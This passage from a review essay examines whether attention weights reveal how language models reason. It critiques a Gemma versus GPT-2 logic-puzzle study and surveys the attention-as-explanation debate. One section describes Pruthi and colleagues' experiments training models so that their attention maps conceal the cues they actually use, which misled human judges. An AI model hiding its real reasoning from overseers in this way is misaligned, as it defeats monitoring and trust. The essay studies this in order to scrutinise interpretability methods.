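For "is", P is 0.4/0.7 + 0.1/0.2 + 0.1/0.1 = 2.07. The last term is 1 in any causal map, because only the last token can attend to itself. The formula therefore favours the end of the text, whereas column sums favour the beginning. In a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, S is about 4.3 for the second token, 1.5 for the fiftieth and 4.6 for the last. Hsiao and Dutta faulted GPT-2 for high scores on "irrelevant" tokens such as "Every" and "is". The text they analysed ends in "is", so the formula itself raises that token's score in both Gemma and GPT-2.

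A strong sink makes P the larger part of the score, because the P values always add up to T − 1, while the G values add up only to the attention that the first token did not receive. In the example, these totals are 3 and 1.

As a result, the score can stay almost the same when the weight that the claim is about changes a lot. Suppose "is" gave 0.1 to "transparent" and 0.4 to "Wren", instead of 0.4 and 0.1. The weight on "transparent" in the predicting row would fall by three quarters, but its final score would fall only from 0.45 to 0.42. Its G would drop, but its P would rise because "transparent" would supply a larger share of its own incoming attention.

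The code behind the published picture may not follow the printed formula. If it rescaled the rows of B and then added up the columns, the multiplication by G would no longer cancel, and P would measure attention received from the rest of the text. In the example, "transparent" would then score 1.00, "Wren" 0.14 and "is" 0.04. Anyone reproducing the picture must first find out which version the code uses. Even the second version adds up attention from every reading position, including those in the three worked examples, where the model was still far from the last step of the Wren proof.

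### What the coloured text showed

Hsiao and Dutta found high scores for "loud", "liquid" and "transparent" in Gemma's map. The first two words don't occur in the Wren question, so they must come from the worked examples, and either would have been a wrong answer. They also based their claim about parts of speech on this observation. They showed the scores as shades of background colour, without numbers for individual words, so it is hard to tell how much "transparent" stood out.

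Comparing the two maps could be misleading because each is rescaled so that its highest score is 1. If one token in GPT-2's map had an exceptionally high S, "transparent" would look pale even if its S were as high as in Gemma's map. A fair comparison would need the unscaled values, or at least the rank of "transparent" among all the tokens in each text.

There is also no reason to pair the first head in Gemma's last layer with the first head in GPT-2's, because training doesn't put heads in any particular order. *Attention-Seeker*, a later method for finding key phrases by Lopez Zapata, Tang and Shimada, selects layers and heads automatically for each text, because earlier methods had left that choice to manual tuning. Hsiao and Dutta took their token-level scores from one of Gemma's 672 heads and one of GPT-2's 144.

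### The heads of the last layer, one by one

Hsiao and Dutta then examined every head in the last layer of both models. They used raw attention weights from a single row of each map, which avoids the problems of the score. Excluding the first token, "transparent" received the largest weight in 13 of Gemma's 16 heads. In GPT-2, "ster", the first piece of "sterpus", received the largest weight in 4 of 12 heads.

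The captions show that the two models were given different texts and that the rows come from different points in the prediction, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

| | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the text | Wren is transparent | Wren is a |
| Row shown | transparent | a |
| What the model predicts from that row | What follows "transparent" | What follows "a" |
| Token with the largest weight | transparent | ster |
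| Heads with this pattern | 13 of 16 | 4 of 12 |

Gemma had already received "transparent" when it computed this row, and it uses the row to predict the next token, which in the expected proof is a full stop. In the 13 heads, therefore, "transparent" is attending either to itself or to one of its three earlier occurrences. Many heads attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and they would do so whether the word was right or wrong. Measuring attention to the correct next word requires the row for "is".

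GPT-2's row shows attention to an upcoming word, because the model is about to produce "ster" and some heads attend to an earlier "ster". Hsiao and Dutta call this the incorrect token, but the mistake was writing "a" after "Wren is", and "sterpus" is the natural continuation after that. GPT-2, the model that failed, is therefore the only one in the comparison whose heads demonstrably attend to an upcoming word. If anything, this suggests that models attend to the word they are about to write, whether or not it leads to a correct proof.

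The captions may be wrong, since the later ones for GPT-2's maps name Gemma by mistake. Still, every caption for Gemma's maps has the text ending in "transparent", and the finding about "ster" makes sense only if GPT-2's text ended in "a". Unless all of Gemma's captions are wrong, the 13 and the 4 measure different things, and their difference is not evidence of which model reasons better.

The 13 heads are not independent pieces of evidence either, because Gemma 2 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. When "transparent" has a key that stands out, it can attract attention from all the heads in a group at once.

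Neither analysis gives the attention weight on "transparent" in the row for "is", which is the number that would matter most. The coloured text ends at the right place but combines all the rows. The per-head maps show a single row, which for Gemma is the wrong one.

### From one pair of answers to a general claim

Hsiao and Dutta concluded that models capable of correct reasoning "tend to" give higher scores to the next expected token. This suggests a pattern across models, but they examined only one model that succeeded and one that failed, on one prompt. With one correct and one incorrect answer, there is only one pair to rank, so an uninformative score would still achieve a perfect AUROC half the time.

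The two models also differ in many other ways. Gemma 2 9B has about 74 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and 42 layers instead of 12. It came out five years later, and its developers trained it on different data and then taught it to follow instructions. The models also divide text differently. By default, Gemma's tokenizer puts a special start marker in front of the text and GPT-2's doesn't, so leaving out the "first token" may have removed a marker from Gemma's map but an ordinary word or letter from GPT-2's. Any of these differences could change an attention map for reasons unrelated to the proof.

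Hsiao and Dutta could have made much better comparisons with the models they already had. SmolLM2-135M got 68 implication-elimination questions right and 32 wrong, so they could have compared right and wrong answers within one model. They had also fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on 1,800 worked examples covering all six rules, which raised its accuracy on implication elimination above 90%. Comparing GPT-2 before and after this training, on the same text, would have kept its size, architecture and tokenizer constant. If the weight on "transparent" in the row for "is" had risen along with accuracy, that would have supported the claim, although fine-tuning also changes much else inside a model.

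Such a test would also need harder puzzles. Adding "Lempuses are opaque" to the Wren question, for example, would give the model a second property to choose from. This would distinguish a head that attends to the right word, "transparent", from one that attends to any adjective. Asking what follows about Wren, instead of giving the conclusion, would prevent the model from copying the answer from the "Prove" sentence.

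Even a clear difference would not show whether the attention affected the answer. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) took a more direct approach to very similar puzzles, with premises such as "Lempuses are tumpuses" and "Max is a lempus". It identified the heads that matter for each part of the task by disabling heads and measuring accuracy. Hsiao and Dutta changed nothing inside either model. They suggested that attention "may play a crucial role" in logical inference. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiment could not have disproved it.

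Their positive finding is therefore small. On a single easy proof, one attention head in a model that succeeded gave high scores to the correct word and at least two wrong ones, and the corresponding picture for a much smaller model that failed looked different. This is enough to justify a proper test, but it doesn't establish that attention differs between right and wrong reasoning, or provide any evidence on whether attention predicts or explains correct answers.

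Nobody seems to have directly replicated or tested the claim since. *Analysis of Emergence of Reasoning in Language Models*, a closely related NeurIPS 2025 paper, also studies the point at which models begin to reason, and may have grown out of the same work. Its abstract relates the number of heads to the number of reasoning paths a model can follow, and describes using "attention unembedding" to identify which tokens the heads write into the model's main vectors. It doesn't repeat the claim about correct next words. The paper covers only models with fewer than three billion parameters, which excludes Gemma 2 9B, the one model in which Hsiao and Dutta had seen the pattern.

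## Does attention to the right part of speech matter?

The second half of Hsiao and Dutta's claim is that models that reason correctly give more attention to words of the right part of speech. It rests on three adjectives in Gemma's map: "loud", "liquid" and "transparent". The first two come from the worked examples, so high scores on them could reflect grammar but not the facts about Wren.

### Why grammar doesn't settle the next word

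In English, "is" can be followed by an adjective, a noun phrase or "not", and these puzzles use all three. In an appendix, Hsiao and Dutta give an example with the premise "Alex is an impus" and the conclusion "Alex is not floral". GPT-2's "Wren is a sterpus" is therefore just as grammatical as "Wren is transparent". An adjective was the right part of speech only because the right answer was an adjective, so a model that finds the right answer has also found the right part of speech.

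A model could also choose an adjective by imitating the worked examples. Proofs of this type state a fact about an individual, then a rule, then the conclusion. The examples probably concluded that something was "loud" or "liquid", which would show that the third sentence ends in an adjective. A head that retrieved the endings of earlier proofs would give these words large weights without inferring anything about Wren. GPT-2's mistake may have been a failure to follow this format.

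Three words are also too few to show a preference for adjectives. Showing one would require comparing the share of attention that all adjectives receive with the share that other words receive, and with the share that adjectives receive in other heads.

### Grammatical heads in BERT and GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) calculated how much of each head's attention went to each part of speech in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They left out the first token, which received 57% of all attention. Nouns received 21% of the remainder on average, but 43% in one head of the tenth layer. For 13 of 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave that part of speech more than twice its average share. The five heads that most favoured determiners, such as "the" and "every", were all in the first four layers, while the five that most favoured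 proper nouns were all in the last three.

The model was GPT-2 small, the same one that failed on the Wren question, so having heads that favour particular parts of speech is not enough for correct reasoning.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied grammatical relations instead. For each word, it treated the other word to which an attention head gave the most weight as that head's prediction of a related word. It checked these predictions against grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* sentences and compared the heads with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

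| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | the key | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | open the door | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Adjective and the noun it modifies | a loud noise | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | door key | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The result for direct objects is impressive, but the best head for adjectives was only 7.3 percentage points better than always choosing the next word. That head also has no exact counterpart in GPT-2 or Gemma, because their causal masks prevent an adjective from attending forward to its noun as it does in BERT. In "Wren is transparent", the adjective also follows "is" instead of standing before a noun.

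Attention can also match grammatical relations without depending on them. In Vig and Belinkov's study, the GPT-2 head that best matched these relations attended to the previous token. The share of its attention that linked grammatically related tokens was 42%, the same as the chance that two adjacent tokens in their corpus were related.

Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that followed single grammatical relations, but none that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. They then trained BERT further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The relations they could recover from attention hardly changed. A model can therefore learn an inference task without its attention following grammar more closely.

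Later work has confirmed that such heads exist. A 2025 review, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, describes them as well documented, including heads for adjectives that modify nouns. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found that a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to function words in models trained on text with natural function words.

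Two recent papers tested how model components affect sentence structure by intervening on them rather than measuring attention weights. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from another prompt. This shifted predictions towards a different sentence structure in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, while the effect in mGPT was more spread out. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) set the outputs of heads and feed-forward blocks to zero while a model transformed sentences. It attributed 65% of the total effect to the feed-forward blocks and 35% to attention. Much of the computation that determines grammatical form may therefore not be visible in an attention map.

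### Punctuation as a store of information

A large attention weight on a full stop may be wasted, or it may retrieve information stored there. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, measured attention weights and treated much of the attention to punctuation and special tokens as noise. Their design averages several sets of attention logits before the softmax, which reduces this attention without eliminating it. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, using it in the upper half of the layers raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 47.2% to 48.9%. A rival design that can give these tokens negative weights reached 47.6%. The difference between the two designs' results is weak evidence that some attention to punctuation is useful, because the designs also differ in other ways.

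Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested storage more directly, by changing tokens' vectors between layers instead of measuring attention. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In each of GPT-2's last five layers, accuracy stayed high when they zeroed the vectors at all tokens except full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they zeroed only the vectors at those punctuation marks. Both results held in only one of DeepSeek's layers and in none of Gemma's.

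The GPT-2 result is less surprising than it sounds, because the question mark ends the prompt and the model presumably produces its answer there. By the last layers, that position would contain the answer whatever the token was. Keeping only the question mark was indeed enough in these five layers.

A second experiment gives better evidence of storage. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with the one from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. DeepSeek's answer matched the other prompt about 60% of the time when they replaced the vector at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect on Gemma. In some models, the full stop after "Sterpuses are transparent" might therefore carry the information that a later position needs, so a small attention weight on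 "transparent" would not show that the model had not used the rule.

Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the final adjective in rules such as "All blue things are nice". The models' answers matched the new adjective at least 40% of the time at every layer, which they interpret as continued processing of the adjective. However, a replacement after the last layer comes too late to affect the position that gives the answer, so the 40% there is probably how often the answers would have matched without the replacement.

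### Word classes in answers and reasoning traces

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *TPA* that grouping words by part of speech can help detect unsupported statements in answers that models base on retrieved documents. For each word in an answer, they divided the model's probability for that word among seven sources: the question, the documents, the answer so far, the current token, the feed-forward layers, the initial word vector and the final normalization step.

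This measures attention only indirectly. Lu and colleagues first calculate how much each component changes the word's probability, then use attention weights only to divide up the part that comes from attention. Suppose attention in one layer raises the probability of "transparent" by 0.20, and the method credits half of this increase to one head. If 70% of that head's attention is on the documents, their share is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07.

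Lu and colleagues then average each source's contribution separately for nouns, verbs, numerals and so on, and train a classifier on the results. Here the part of speech is that of the word being written, whereas Hsiao and Dutta's claim concerns the words that receive attention. On the larger of two test collections, the grouping raised the F1 score by 0.02 to 0.05 for four models, compared with averaging over all words. (F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unsupported answers that the method catches.)

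Some of this gain may come from the wording of the answers. If an answer contains no numerals, all numeral features are 0, so the features also encode which parts of speech it contains. A control classifier given only that information would show how much the seven sources add. The patterns differ between models. In Llama 2 7B, a large contribution from the final normalization step to numerals was a sign of an unsupported answer, but in the 13B version it was a sign of a supported one.

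*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) classifies the tokens in reasoning traces by function instead of grammar. It measures their importance by repeatedly deleting the token whose removal leaves the remaining reasoning and the answer most probable, so tokens deleted later count as more important. In 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, equations and mathematical symbols tended to remain longest. Pronouns and other referring expressions were deleted early, while words that narrate the reasoning were deleted at roughly the average rate.

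These differences shrank when Singh and Hakkani-Tür considered only the probability of the answer. So part of the ordering seems to reflect which tokens keep the written reasoning probable, rather than which ones the answer depends on.

They then recorded the average attention weight each token received from later tokens in every head, and trained a small neural network to predict the deletion results from these averages. The network trained on 200 solutions, and its predictions for 1,000 others had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual results. Attention therefore contains a good deal of information about which tokens matter by this measure. But all the solutions led to correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether models give symbols less attention when reasoning badly.

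### A test with two adjectives

To separate grammar from inference, a prompt needs at least two adjectives, only one of which follows from the premises. Consider these two versions of the Wren puzzle:

- Sterpuses are transparent. Lempuses are opaque. Wren is a sterpus. Therefore, Wren is
- Sterpuses are transparent. Lempuses are opaque. Wren is a lempus. Therefore, Wren is

The right answer is "transparent" in the first version and "opaque" in the second. Each adjective occurs once, in the same place in both versions, and only the word that says what Wren is changes. The model should answer without first writing out a proof, because restating "Sterpuses are transparent" would put a second copy of the right adjective just before the answer.

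The relevant weights are in the row for the last "is". The table shows invented weights for three heads, each with 0.60 of its attention on adjectives.

| Head | Wren is a sterpus: transparent / opaque | Wren is a lempus: transparent / opaque | Total on adjectives | Average lead of the right adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours all adjectives equally | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
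| Favours the latest adjective | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Follows the premises | 0.45 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A part-of-speech score would be the same for all three heads. The lead (the weight on the right adjective minus the weight on the wrong one) identifies the third head. Using the second version alone would be misleading, because the head that favours the latest adjective also has a lead of 0.30 there. A full test would also swap the order of the two rules and swap the adjectives in them, making eight versions of each puzzle.

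Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran the closest published experiment, on word meaning instead of logic. They measured the attention weight from an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". In the very small Pythia-14M, one head's average weight on this word was 0.76. They then put "kind of" between the two words in some sentences, and in others replaced the disambiguating adjective with a verb. The heads identified in Pythia-14M were highly sensitive to position and part of speech, while the larger Pythia-410M had several that were less affected by these changes. Disabling the identified heads made both models worse at telling meanings apart, especially the smaller one. A head can therefore help a model distinguish meanings even when its attention depends on an adjective being in the usual place.

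Even the third head in the table might only be matching words, since "sterpus" and "transparent" appear in the same rule. A harder puzzle would put a step between them: "Sterpuses are brimpuses. Brimpuses are transparent. Lempuses are opaque. Wren is a sterpus." Changing the first sentence to "Sterpuses are lempuses" makes "opaque" the right answer, although neither adjective appears in the same sentence as "sterpus".

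To connect attention with correctness, a researcher would run many such puzzles on one model and sort the results by what the model writes next. The most informative cases are those where it writes the wrong adjective, because the grammar is right and the inference is wrong. If the total weight on adjectives is just as high in these cases as before right answers, that weight reflects grammar at most. If the lead is positive before right answers and negative before wrong ones, attention follows the model's choice of adjective, but it might only favour whichever word the model is about to write. The lead also cannot detect errors on its own, because calculating it requires knowing which adjective is right.

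## Does a large attention weight show that a token influenced the output?

An attention head may give a token a large weight even though the model would have written the same thing without that token. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how well attention weights indicate a token's influence on the output. Attention weights can explain a correct reasoning step only if the tokens with large weights helped produce it.

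### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reflects what produced the output, while a plausible one makes sense to the reader. If an attention map highlights "waste" in a negative film review, the explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the word contributed to the negative verdict. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the dispute, that neither quality guarantees the other. A model may work in a way that no reader would find sensible, in which case a faithful explanation would be implausible.

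Most of the early experiments used small recurrent classifiers instead of transformers. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, updating a vector as it goes, and the bidirectional version does this from both ends. A single attention layer then averages the vectors at all the words, and the last layer turns the average into a prediction:

prediction = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T))

Here h₁ to h_T are the vectors at the T words, α₁ to α_T are their attention weights, and θ is a vector learned in training. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a review is positive. This setting favours attention as an explanation, because only one set of attention weights comes between the words' vectors and the prediction.

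### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed.

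They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table shows the average τ for four of the tasks, with two values where the results differed between classes.

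| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient in a simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Post about baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Question that requires two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The simpler model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suggest that attention does worse in the recurrent model because the vector at each position combines information from many words. A large weight at the position of "waste" is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

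One objection is that the other two measures may be wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither is a ground truth, and Neely and colleagues' warning that agreement between methods cannot show which one is right also applies here. Another objection is that a text contains many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise and lowers τ. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, which on average exceeded attention's agreement with either by more than 0.2. Noise also doesn't explain the high values of τ in the simpler model. In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted this part of the argument.

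### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one would be misleading.

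The method often found very different weights that barely changed the prediction. But when the recurrent model recognized diabetes in a patient's record, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in such records are almost conclusive.

Different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. For example, suppose a review has three words, whose vectors give −6, −4 and −2 when multiplied by θ.

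| Attention weights | Weighted sum | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.6 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −4 | 0.018 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | −3 + 0 − 1 = −4 | 0.018 |

The middle word gets most of the attention in the first row and none in the second. If the model computed the first row, the middle word supplied 3.2 of the 4 points. The alternative weights show that the same result was possible without the middle word, but they don't show that the word contributed nothing.

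Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They also objected that the altered weights did not come from any model. A trained model computes its weights from the text using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. For the average film review in the data, which has 179 words, this meant choosing 179 weights that only had to sum to 1 and produce the right prediction.

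Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative attention weights separately for each text. To test how much this freedom mattered, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original's. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On film reviews, one of these models had an average divergence of 0.41 and an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902. A working model can therefore produce very different attention, although the weights could not diverge as far as Jain and Wallace's.

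Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the original weights contained useful information. They trained a simple model that processed each word without its neighbours, and they imposed attention weights from different sources on it. The table shows the model's F1 score for each source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
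| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, and the deliberately different weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. The original attention had therefore picked out words that matter for the task. This does not show that the recurrent model relied on those words, because weights can mark informative words without faithfully explaining a particular model's decision.

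Some of the tasks could not have settled the dispute. With equal weights on every word, the recurrent model's F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. If a model performs almost as well with equal weights, rearranging the weights will have little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results are still a reason for caution about seeking a single faithful explanation in attention weights, but do not invalidate using the weights for plausible explanations.

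### Removing the items with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested models that classify questions by topic or reviews by rating, with 5 or 10 classes. They set individual attention weights to 0, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different class. Zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases neither changed the class.

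Removing a token with a large attention weight could barely change the output simply because other tokens carry the same information. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sport may contain several sentences that would each be enough to identify the topic, so removing one has little effect even if the model used it. Kadem and Zheng raise the same problem for parts of a model. If two heads do the same thing, both may look unimportant when each is disabled alone.

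Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the model's predicted class changed. If attention ranked items by importance, removing those with the largest weights first should change the class after few removals. This order often needed fewer removals than a random order, but starting with the largest gradients often needed fewer still. In every model that combined information from neighbouring words, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. For some models, the class changed only after a large part of the text had been removed, including many items with tiny weights.

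Attention performed much better in models that did not combine information before the attention layer, where it did about as well as the gradient or better. Jain and Wallace had similarly found much closer agreement in their simpler model. Both studies suggest that much of the problem comes from treating a weight on a position as a weight on the word there.

Serrano and Smith did not test transformers, and their method would be hard to apply to next-word prediction. With tens of thousands of possible next words, almost any change might alter the model's choice. Measuring the change in the probability of one particular word, such as "transparent", would be more informative.

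### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection that altered weights come from no real model. They trained classifiers with an added penalty for attending to certain words:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention on the chosen words, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is 0 when a is 0 and grows without limit as a approaches 1. Pruthi and colleagues chose words that the models needed for high accuracy. In one task, a model had to decide from a short biography whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, and gender was a useful clue in the data. The table shows results for BERT, a transformer, with λ = 0.1 and attention averaged over heads.

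| Task | Penalized words | Accuracy without these words | Accuracy before and after the penalty | Attention on the words before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Words that reveal gender | 95.0% | 97.2%, 97.2% | 13.9%, 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Words that reveal gender | 72.8% | 100%, 99.9% | 80.8%, below 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a review with an unrelated sentence added | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 90.9% | 59.0%, below 0.01% |

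In the last task, BERT gave almost no attention to the review but classified it as accurately as before. It must still have used the review, because it could not have reached that accuracy from the unrelated sentence. Smaller models sometimes lost accuracy. A recurrent model's accuracy on the same task fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that smaller models kept using information from penalized words despite the penalty. A recurrent model can carry information from a pronoun to the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention step. When the researchers set the attention weights on the pronouns to 0 after training, such a model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A model that could not move information this way learned longer vectors for the penalized words instead, which compensates for small weights.

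They also showed three graduate students attention maps from recurrent models that had learned to use gender in the physician task. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps and none when they saw manipulated ones, although the models' accuracy was about the same. The manipulated maps were unfaithful, but the students still rated them 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, slightly below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps.

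These experiments show that a small attention weight is poor evidence that a model ignored a word. They do not show that attention is equally misleading in ordinary models, because ordinary training includes no such penalty.

### Why the problem remains in transformers

In a transformer, information from a token can reach the prediction by many routes across positions and layers. A token can receive a large weight in a head that hardly affects the prediction, and many small weights can together have a significant effect.

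The mixing of information across tokens that caused problems in recurrent models also occurs in transformers. It probably explains why attention matched the effect of replacing words only in the first layer of Abnar and Zuidema's verb model.

A token with a large attention weight may also have little effect because its value is tiny, as at attention sinks, or because the values cancel out. A value can also make a word less likely, even though its attention weight is never negative. In the Wren example, suppose that a head's effect on the logit of "transparent" is the first entry of its output minus the second.

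| Earlier token | Weight | Value | Effect on the logit of "transparent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| transparent | 0.67 | (1, 0) | +0.67 |
| sterpus | 0.24 | (0, 1) | −0.24 |
| Wren | 0.09 | (1, 1) | 0 |

"Sterpus" has the second-largest weight but works against "transparent", and the two entries of the value at "Wren" cancel out.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the part of the input with the largest weight works against the model's answer. Their test removes or masks that part and checks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the confidence rises, the part had been working against the answer, and the explanation fails the test. They used eight models, two of which were transformers that answer questions about images. The table gives the failure rates.

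| Score | Business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × its gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient of an attention weight shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the model's confidence. Neither the weight itself nor the length of the value vector shows this direction. Even the product of weight and gradient often failed more in the transformers than in the other models. Removing an input can also make the text unnatural, so Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing inputs.

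The argument that different weights can have the same effect also has a mathematical version. Suppose a head reads 100 positions and its values have 64 entries. A change to the weights must satisfy 65 equations to keep their sum at 1 and leave the head's output the same, one for the sum and one for each entry of the output. That leaves at least 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the head's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the head's queries and keys may be unable to produce the altered weights.

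Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention as an explanation. They isolate the components of the attention weights that have an effect, which they call efficient attention, and report that these play a causal role in predictions that require context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), another mathematical study, found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate.

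### A transformer for elliptic curves

A small model trained on a number theory problem shows how attention can be broadly right but wrong in detail. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The models had to distinguish curves with finitely many points with rational coordinates (rank 0) from a class of curves with infinitely many (rank 1). The input for each curve was a list of 128 numbers. The numbers at prime positions come from counting points on the curve in modular arithmetic, and they determine the others. The Mestre-Nagao heuristic estimates the rank from a weighted sum of the numbers at prime positions.

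The models were about 99% accurate. In 50 training runs, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest, reflecting the special role of primes.

Konda used activation patching to find out which positions mattered in one representative model. This means running the model on a rank-1 curve, replacing the vector at one position with the vector from a rank-0 curve, and measuring how far the output moves towards the rank-0 result. An effect of 1 would be a complete change. Konda averaged the effects over 200 pairs of curves.

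| Position | Effect of patching | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | Below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | Below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Those ten included position 31, which had the largest effect and received almost no attention, and three non-prime positions, which also received negligible attention.

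The contrast may be less stark than it looks. The weights come from one of the layer's four heads, and another head may have attended to position 31. All the effects are small, and the difference between positions 31 and 13 could be due to chance. The result for position 11 is also odd because the heuristic gives 11 more weight than 31, and Konda found that the model's most informative neuron follows the heuristic closely. Patching is also an imperfect measure of importance, since its effect depends on how much the two curves differ at a position. Still, the prime with the largest attention weight in this head was one of the least influential.

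### Sentences in reasoning traces

In a long reasoning trace, knowing which sentences mattered is often more useful than knowing which tokens did. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of sentences in three ways, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and analysed one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

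They first used resampling, in which they cut a trace off just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in place. If the final answers differed between the two sets, the sentence had influenced the outcome. With the sentence removed, the model often wrote nearly the same one again, so they counted only continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning. They could also use these data to see how a sentence affects later ones. In a problem about page numbers, a planning sentence about counting the 4s in the units place made the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" more likely by 39 percentage points.

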